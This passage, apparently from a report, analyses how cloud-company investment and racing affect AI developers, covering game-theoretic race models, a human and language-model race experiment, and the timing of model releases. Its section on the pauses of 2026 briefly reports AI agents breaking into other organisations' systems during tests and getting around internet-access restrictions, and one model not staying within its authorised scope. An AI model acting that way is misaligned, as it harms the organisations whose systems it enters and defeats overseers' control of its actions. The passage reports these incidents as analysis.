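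A duty of equal treatment would require a cloud company, after it invests, to offer unconnected developers the same prices, chips and place in its marketplace as its partners. This would directly address the danger of foreclosure without taking away the developers' funding. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for rules of this kind, as well as for structural separation and public alternatives.

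Equal treatment is hard to define when customers want different things. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, while a startup may need a few thousand chips for a month. A lower price for Anthropic could reflect a lower risk for Amazon or an attempt to favour its partner, and a regulator would need detailed cost data to tell the difference. During a shortage, the regulator might also have to decide who gets the chips. Equal treatment is easier to enforce in marketplaces, where a regulator can compare fees, launch dates and search rankings.

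Separation would remove the conflict of interest by barring a company from running both a large cloud business and a frontier model business. To work, it would also have to cover shares in outside developers. A cloud platform with no model of its own and no stake in another developer's would have little reason to refuse to supply a small developer.

But separation could also remove a strong competitor. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains Gemini, and it funds the research with revenue from its other businesses. If it had to sell Gemini or its cloud business, Gemini's owner would need outside funding and compute, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Banning cloud companies from holding shares in developers would be less disruptive, but it would leave the compute contracts in place, and these can weaken the incentive to compete about as much as the shares do.

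Public compute would give developers a supplier that has no competing models of its own. Governments already fund supercomputers that researchers and some companies can use for AI, but these are small compared with the systems used for frontier training. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly a fortieth of the number at Colossus 1. Matching a frontier developer's capacity would cost tens of billions of dollars, and officials would have to choose which companies received it. At their present size, public machines can support academic research and smaller models but cannot replace Amazon or Google as a supplier to a company like Anthropic.

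## Why would competing developers take risks that none of them wants?

Racing means developing or releasing faster than a firm would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of how developers can end up racing even when they all fear a disaster. A developer that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning but removes only part of the danger, because its rivals carry on. They may therefore all move faster than they would if they could decide together.

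### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance.

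A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.6, both have an enmity of 0.6, and both know these numbers. Without a rival, the leader would choose a safety level of 1. But the rival could then win by choosing a level just below 0.7, which would give it almost 0.7 instead of the 0.4 it gets by losing. The leader has to cut its own level to 0.5, where the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. The rival would then have to go below 0.2 to win, so winning is worth at most 0.2 to it, and losing is worth the same amount (0.5 × 0.4).

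The leader still wins, but with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the leader had won with full precautions. The leader would have got 1 instead of 0.5, and the rival 0.4 instead of 0.2. They cannot reach that outcome because the leader knows that if it took full precautions, the rival would take fewer to get ahead.

In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and doesn't depend on the leader's own enmity. Lower levels can also be stable, but both teams prefer this one. In the example, halving the gap raises the chance of disaster to 75 percent, while halving the rival's enmity instead reduces it to zero.

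### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster under their assumptions when two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
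| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to cut its safety level sharply to have any chance of winning, and stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. A team without this information cannot tell whether it is weak, so it keeps more of its precautions. But in the last row, where enmity is 0.5, learning about the rival lowers the risk, because a team that is far ahead can see that it has room to be careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

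Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and enmity is 1, that chance is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Adding a third team can slightly lower the risk in one exceptional case, when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing. At an enmity of 0.1, the risk falls from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions. This effect outweighs the extra rivalry only when enmity is below one seventh.

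### The prize and the shared danger

Armstrong's model cannot estimate how much time a race would save or how much a speed limit would help. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates both. In Gan's model, three developers start when AI can automate machine learning engineering and finish when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research into more capable models.

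More capability research makes the race end sooner. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for more months. A catastrophe at any one of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

In a race among three developers, two forces push each one to move faster. The first is the contest for the prize. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds against a given rival by about 8 percent, but if all three finish a month earlier, nobody's odds change, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. With three developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

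Gan calculates how much safer a month of delay must make the industry before a developer accepts it. Waiting a month lowers a developer's expected value by 0.25 percent through discounting (money that arrives later is worth less) and by another 2.5 percent because the developer becomes less likely to win the prize. Since the developer counts only a third of the danger, it accepts the delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard falls by at least three times the combined loss, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, which limits every developer at once, their odds of winning don't change and the calculation includes all the danger, so a fall of 0.25 points is enough.

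| Case | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest remains | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 69-month rule is close to a halt in capability research. Developers still finish because compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A government or an industry group seems unlikely to keep to such a rule for almost six years. A rule that delays the finish by a year is more realistic, but it would still leave the chance of catastrophe at nearly half.

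How much the contest seems to matter depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only another 39 percent. The two forces multiply each other because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

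### Restraint by one developer, and audits without a speed limit

If one of the three developers cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1 percent. Everyone would be somewhat safer, but few shareholders would accept such a drop in their company's chance of winning.

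Audits that do not limit speed, such as those in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, could still make developers do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing developers would also raise their capability research, from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4.1 percent if developers also followed a common rule on speed.

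The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive instead. With 25 percent more learning from the same compute, the risk would fall to 63 percent if developers kept their old speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66 percent. Safer methods make speed less dangerous, so developers use part of the improvement to go faster.

A fall from 75 to 54 percent would still be a large improvement, so Gan's results are not an argument against audits. Gan also assumes that auditors can only raise the amount or productivity of safety work. But an auditor who found a serious flaw and persuaded a developer to hold back a model would slow the race directly.

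### Where the numbers come from, and when they fail

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI. Both figures are judgements about a possible future. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows what could explain a race at this speed, and how a common rule would change it under the same assumptions, but it cannot show that developers are in such a race.

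If the estimated chance of catastrophe at full speed is lowered to 25 percent, the common rule reduces that chance to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap instead of 65 percent, averaged over the two orders of removal.

Under some inputs, no strength of contest can explain a race in which developers spend half their compute on capability research. This happens when the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, because slowing down would then keep developers at very dangerous stages for longer. It also happens when more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones, or when strict safety rules would leave the risk above about 49 percent, compared with 40 percent in the worked example.

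The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than these because it applies only if a fast race takes place. If the true figure were 10 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would be enough to make developers go faster than he assumes, even without a prize.

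### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers keep the same research share throughout, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparations for AI, rises at a constant rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

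Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and the threshold for safe development rises half as fast as the firms can develop. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without any risk. Both are therefore better off keeping pace with it if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 percent a year.

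Two competing developers may race even when neither wants the risk. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm races or holds back depending on which it expects the other to do. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace, while at high risk, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but never rules out a race.

Competing developers can show restraint because a firm that jumps ahead soon faces a rival that is catching up, and endangers its own profits in the meantime. This deterrent is weaker when rivals see a new model only once it is deployed, because a developer that speeds up can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

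Information therefore has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong's one-off race, a team can use it to see how far it must cut its precautions. In a race that goes on for years, firms can also use it to detect a rival that has stopped holding back. AI developers are closer to the second situation, so the case for disclosing internal capabilities is stronger than Armstrong's result suggests. Fudenberg and Koh also show that self-interest can slow a race if the danger is high enough, a possibility that Gan excludes by fixing each developer's research share.

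### What investment changes

None of these models includes a platform company that owns shares in developers. But investment could affect four things they include: how many developers race, what compute costs, how large the prize is and how bad it is to lose.

Amazon's early money probably helped keep Anthropic in the race, and in Gan's calculation the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of racing developers. Two developers take 28 months and face a 53 percent risk, while three take 18 months and face a 75 percent risk. With four or five, capability research reaches its upper limit of 95 percent of compute and the risk rises to 81 percent. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

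These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, having more of them can make each one slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Open research would be another exception, because if every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. The leading developers keep their best methods private, so this exception matters little in practice today.

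Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if performance grows faster with compute than safety does, after allowing for more powerful systems being harder to make safe. For example, suppose performance and safety work both scale with the square root of compute. If doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, a developer that doubles its compute for both purposes leaves those odds unchanged. If doubling performance cuts the odds by about 65 percent, doubling the compute for both lowers them by about 16 percent.

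A small discount for a single developer may intensify the race, while a very large one can make disaster unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend heavily on safety. A competition authority would call this loss of competition foreclosure. Subsidising the more careful developer usually makes the race safer if that developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes it more dangerous if the difference is small.

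Actual deals are harder to classify. A developer with unused capacity under a compute commitment may see another training run as almost free. But when customers want more than the developer can serve, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026, every chip it uses for training reduces its sales.

A larger prize also speeds up the race. In Gan's baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's value. The chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent if the prize makes up a quarter and rises to 81 percent if it makes up three quarters. Compute commitments may have a similar effect, because a developer that loses the race still has to pay for the compute. If these commitments halved what each developer was worth apart from the prize, the prize's share would rise from a half to two thirds, which is enough by Gan's formula to push capability research to its limit. On the other hand, money from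 investors helps a losing developer stay in business.

Owning part of a rival could make losing to it less damaging. None of the race models tests this, so it is an inference from those models and the economics of part-ownership. Suppose Anthropic leads in the two-team example and Google is its rival. If Google's 13.4 percent stake gave it that share of Anthropic's winnings, Google's enmity would fall from 0.6 to about 0.47. Anthropic could then raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 36 percent.

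Google's stake in Anthropic would not make the race safer if Google were ahead. The leader's safety level depends on how much the follower minds losing, and Anthropic would gain nothing if Google won. The race between OpenAI and Anthropic would not change either, because neither company is known to own shares in the other. Amazon and Microsoft, which have stakes in both, should want a slower race than either developer does, although they may profit from a fast one because they sell compute.

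### How people and language models played a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each played a technology company against one other person. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

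Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The game reproduces the trap in Armstrong's model. In a nine-round game, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against someone who always chose Safe would win outright and could expect about 99.

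After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players had behaved.

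The clearest other pattern they found was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and the pattern reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

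A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models. They recorded 60 sequences of play for each model and compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
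| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most models followed a few fixed patterns, while the humans varied widely. The models' choices also followed their prompts. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way.

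Language models may also understand the game poorly. In a separate test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The game results are therefore a poor guide to how a developer run by people would behave, or even to how the same models would act under different instructions.

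Pham and colleagues also ran small trials with three, four and five players. In both models they report, the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so this result does not refute the theory that more competitors mean more risk.

The human experiment is more informative about firms, but it covers only part of the problem. Players competed for a prize, and a setback hurt only the winner, so they had no reason to worry about danger to others or about a rival's carelessness. They were also anonymous, could not talk to each other and had a few pounds at stake. Managers at OpenAI or Anthropic have months to decide, face boards, customers and regulators, and can speak publicly about their plans.

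People's tendency to answer one risky move with another is the result most likely to carry over, because it fits both the race models and experiments with other repeated games. But Fernández Domingos and Han found it only after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm it. That experiment could also vary the number of rivals and the size of the prize, which were the same in all three groups.

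## Does strategic investment make developers release models sooner?

A deal with a platform company could speed up a release in four ways. Compute commitments leave the developer with large bills that new sales have to cover. Some of the investment may be paid only if the developer reaches a sales target by a certain date. The investor may want the model for its own product. The developer may also need to show growth before a funding round or stock market listing. Rivalry alone can also make developers hurry, and most accounts of rushed launches emphasize a rival more than an investor.

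### What the compute bills require

Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, would not quite cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, based on figures in Asianet Newsable. Anthropic can't easily reduce these commitments if sales disappoint. About 80 percent of the $518 billion in an earlier draft of its prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports.

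Judging by the revenue, operating loss and compute spending reported in Hindustan Times, Anthropic spent about another $8 billion in the first half of 2026 on staff, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and other costs. If these costs continued at that rate, Anthropic would need about $87 billion in total for the year. Revenue would cover this if it grew by 10 percent a quarter. If these costs instead rose in step with sales, revenue would have to grow by 31 percent a quarter. It had just grown by 47 percent between the second and third quarters.

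If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be between $19 billion and $36 billion short over the year. But it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. That is more than three times the larger shortfall, and the November listing raised roughly $105 billion more. Anthropic could therefore have held back a model for several months in 2026 and still paid its suppliers.

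Anthropic's compute bills will be larger in later years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. An investment manager quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) said Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". Anthropic needs several generations of Claude to sell well to meet those obligations. It can afford to delay one generation but not to stop releasing models for long, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

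A fixed bill also affects the timing of a release less than its size suggests. The developer owes the same amount whether it releases a model in March or in May, so the bill doesn't make March more profitable. Idle chips would make an earlier release slightly more profitable, because the developer could serve new customers without buying more compute. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the saving would be small. It also had few chips to spare, because customers wanted more than it could supply.

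Lease payments would matter much more to a developer that was running out of money. CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately. Managers who feared such a default would have a strong reason to release any model they could sell.

OpenAI is closer to that position than Anthropic. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* compares this with expected revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. Compute alone would cost more than OpenAI expects to earn, and the company plans to spend another $262 billion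 on everything else. The table compares the two developers, but OpenAI's compute figure is a spending plan, while Anthropic's consists of commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Future compute | $900.9 billion committed | $856 billion planned for 2026 to 2030 |
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $36 billion expected in 2026 |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion gained in the first half of 2026 | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 |
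| Cash and investments | $131.7 billion in June 2026 | More than $73 billion after the first quarter of 2026 |

*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) puts OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 at 80 percent more than the company forecast in February. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a reserve of $73 billion and did not need new capital at the time. At the newly forecast rate, that reserve would run out before the end of 2027 unless OpenAI received more money from its March funding round or raised a new one. OpenAI therefore has more reason than Anthropic to keep investors impressed.

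### Sales targets and funding rounds

Amazon's remaining tranches for Anthropic depend on computing capacity, but some of Anthropic's other funding depends on revenue. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom, the interest rate on up to $42 billion of notes rises from 9 to 13 percent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion in interest in the first year. The lender could also convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, so $42 billion of notes would convert into about $49 billion of shares.

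A developer close to missing such a target might release a model sooner, since a new model is one of its best ways to raise sales. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this. According to CNA, Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the Broadcom notes before its listing, so the penalty could hardly have affected its launches before then.

Much more money can depend on investors' expectations. The Paypers (2026) reports that prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month. If disappointing growth was the reason, a successful launch a few months earlier could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars to shareholders.

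The pressure to release models sooner comes from needing outside money, whoever provides it. Venture funds and pension funds that buy listed shares also want growth. A strategic investor can reduce the pressure by giving a developer a large reserve, which lets it wait longer before raising money again. Amazon's early investments helped Anthropic in this way, though the compute contracts that came with them also increased the revenue Anthropic would later need.

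### Bing, Bard and the race of early 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the clearest case of an investor's product schedule bringing a model to the public early. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, two weeks after announcing a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it. People had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI's launch.

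Microsoft's chatbot insulted some users and urged Kevin Roose, a journalist at the *New York Times*, to leave his wife. The company limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch.

Microsoft's executives were open about wanting to beat Google. Satya Nadella told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) describes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry about things the company could fix later.

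Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed them.

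Microsoft hurried to release GPT-4 in its search engine because of competition from Google, but it could do so only because its investment had given it the right to use OpenAI's model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before its own release.

Google reacted quickly even though it had no strategic investor. Its managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022 and announced the chatbot Bard on February 6, the day before Microsoft's launch. According to Grant and Weise, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried in March to stop Bard's release because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google opened it to the public on March 21 and called it an experiment.

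Ordinary shareholders may have added to the pressure on Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, after journalists noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. But managers could also have learned from that loss to check a product more carefully before showing it.

### Shorter tests and a "code red" at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that executives wanted to launch before the conference and that safety staff had only nine days for their tests. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

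Criddle (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

Automation could explain some of the difference, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less testing. Automation is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o, because a rival's conference reportedly determined its release date. Both articles attribute the deadlines to competition from rivals, and neither reports that Microsoft asked for them.

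OpenAI was also responding to Google in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" after the success of Gemini 3. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). Some of those projects could have brought in revenue, and a company that mainly wanted to pay its compute bills would have had a reason to continue the advertising work.

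OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 28 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 98 days after GPT-5. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.4, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI could not have trained a new frontier model from scratch in the days after Altman's announcement, but it may have moved up the launch of one that was nearly ready.

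Better models also helped OpenAI's business shortly before its funding round of February 2026. ChatGPT's growth had slowed, reportedly because users disliked GPT-5, and recovered with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Altman wrote in an internal memo that ChatGPT was again growing by 10 percent a month. This growth must have made OpenAI more attractive to investors, but the code red was reportedly a response to Gemini.

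### The launches of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, first to selected organisations. In October, it was seeking money from investors before Anthropic's listing. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told them that growth had accelerated after Astra's launch, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion and heading for $70 billion by year-end. Astra helped OpenAI raise money, but this doesn't establish that the fundraising determined the release date.

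Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. It had a commercial reason to hurry because it had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter. According to thezvi, customers disliked several of Anthropic's previous models, while Astra was impressive. thezvi expected Opus 5.5 to revive Anthropic's growth in the fourth quarter.

The launch date doesn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic wanted better sales figures for its listing. Only nine days of the third quarter remained, so Opus 5.5 could add little to the last results that investors would see before buying shares. A July launch would have helped much more. Anthropic could still tell investors in October that it had a better model, but the need to respond to Astra explains the launch at least as well.

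### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers also slowed down in 2026 when doing so risked losing customers or investors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most other training and testing of its most capable models.

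OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision became public on September 28, less than a week after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars from investors at the time, so the need to show growth does not always determine whether a developer releases a model.

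OpenAI postponed the stock market listing it had planned for autumn 2026, citing growing public concern about the risks of AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Some experts suspected that it was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses. The delay removed a deadline that might have encouraged faster releases.

Anthropic was already preparing its listing in August when it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after disclosing that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, which has no strategic investor, had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

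These cases are good evidence that developers can hold back a release despite a compute bill or an approaching funding round. They are weaker evidence that such financial pressure doesn't affect their pace. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after serious incidents or test failures, and most known pauses lasted weeks. Both companies still launched a new flagship model in September.

Caution can also be in a developer's financial interest. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". A strategic investor would bear part of that expense through its shares, and its cloud business would lose sales while the model was unavailable. The investor would therefore not always want the earliest possible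 launch.

### Developers with and without strategic investors

A comparison with Google somewhat supports the idea that strategic investment speeds up releases. From November 2025 to June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released five models, not counting smaller models and more expensive versions of the same model. OpenAI's releases ran from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Google released two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93 days apart.

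However, Google's models improved about as much as OpenAI's. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2. By early March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 156.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1, a gain of about nine points for each company. OpenAI spread its progress over more releases. That leaves less time to test each one, but each release may also bring fewer new dangers.

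OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to release often unrelated to who owns their shares. They earn most of their money from AI models, and their customers can switch quickly, whereas integrated developers also have income from other businesses. Developers without a strategic investor have also been racing to keep up, as Meta and xAI each released a new model in April 2026, nine days apart.

How long a model stays ahead is the best measure of competitive pressure between developers. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

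With leads this short, a model held back two months for extra testing may never reach first place. Customers may not switch every time the index changes, especially when the scores are close. But investors and journalists follow these rankings, and a developer that expects its rival to launch next week may decide it cannot wait.

### Separating investment from rivalry

Microsoft had been OpenAI's main investor for more than three years when GPT-4 came out, and it still was when developers' leads over their rivals became much shorter, so its stake can't explain the change. By then, more developers could match OpenAI, including Google, which paid for its own models. The evidence from individual launches also favours rivalry as the explanation, because the reported motives mostly concern the plans of Google or another developer.

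But strategic investment helped create some of that rivalry. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead about five months after Amazon first agreed to invest in Anthropic, though Anthropic might have built that model anyway. By helping a capable competitor stay in the market, an investor can lead other developers to release models sooner, even if it never asks any developer to do so.

The deals may also affect how fast developers build models more than when they decide to release them. More chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. Anthropic put at least 66 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

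Developers also use these contracts to compete for investors. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reports that OpenAI sent its investors a letter in April 2026 presenting its compute capacity as an advantage over Anthropic, and that Anthropic announced its larger deal with Amazon the following week. One developer's compute commitment can therefore push another to make a larger one, which it has to pay for with future sales.

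Investors can also slow a developer down. Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the computing capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). The shortage held back sales and probably research. Anthropic partly made up for it by buying compute elsewhere at higher prices.

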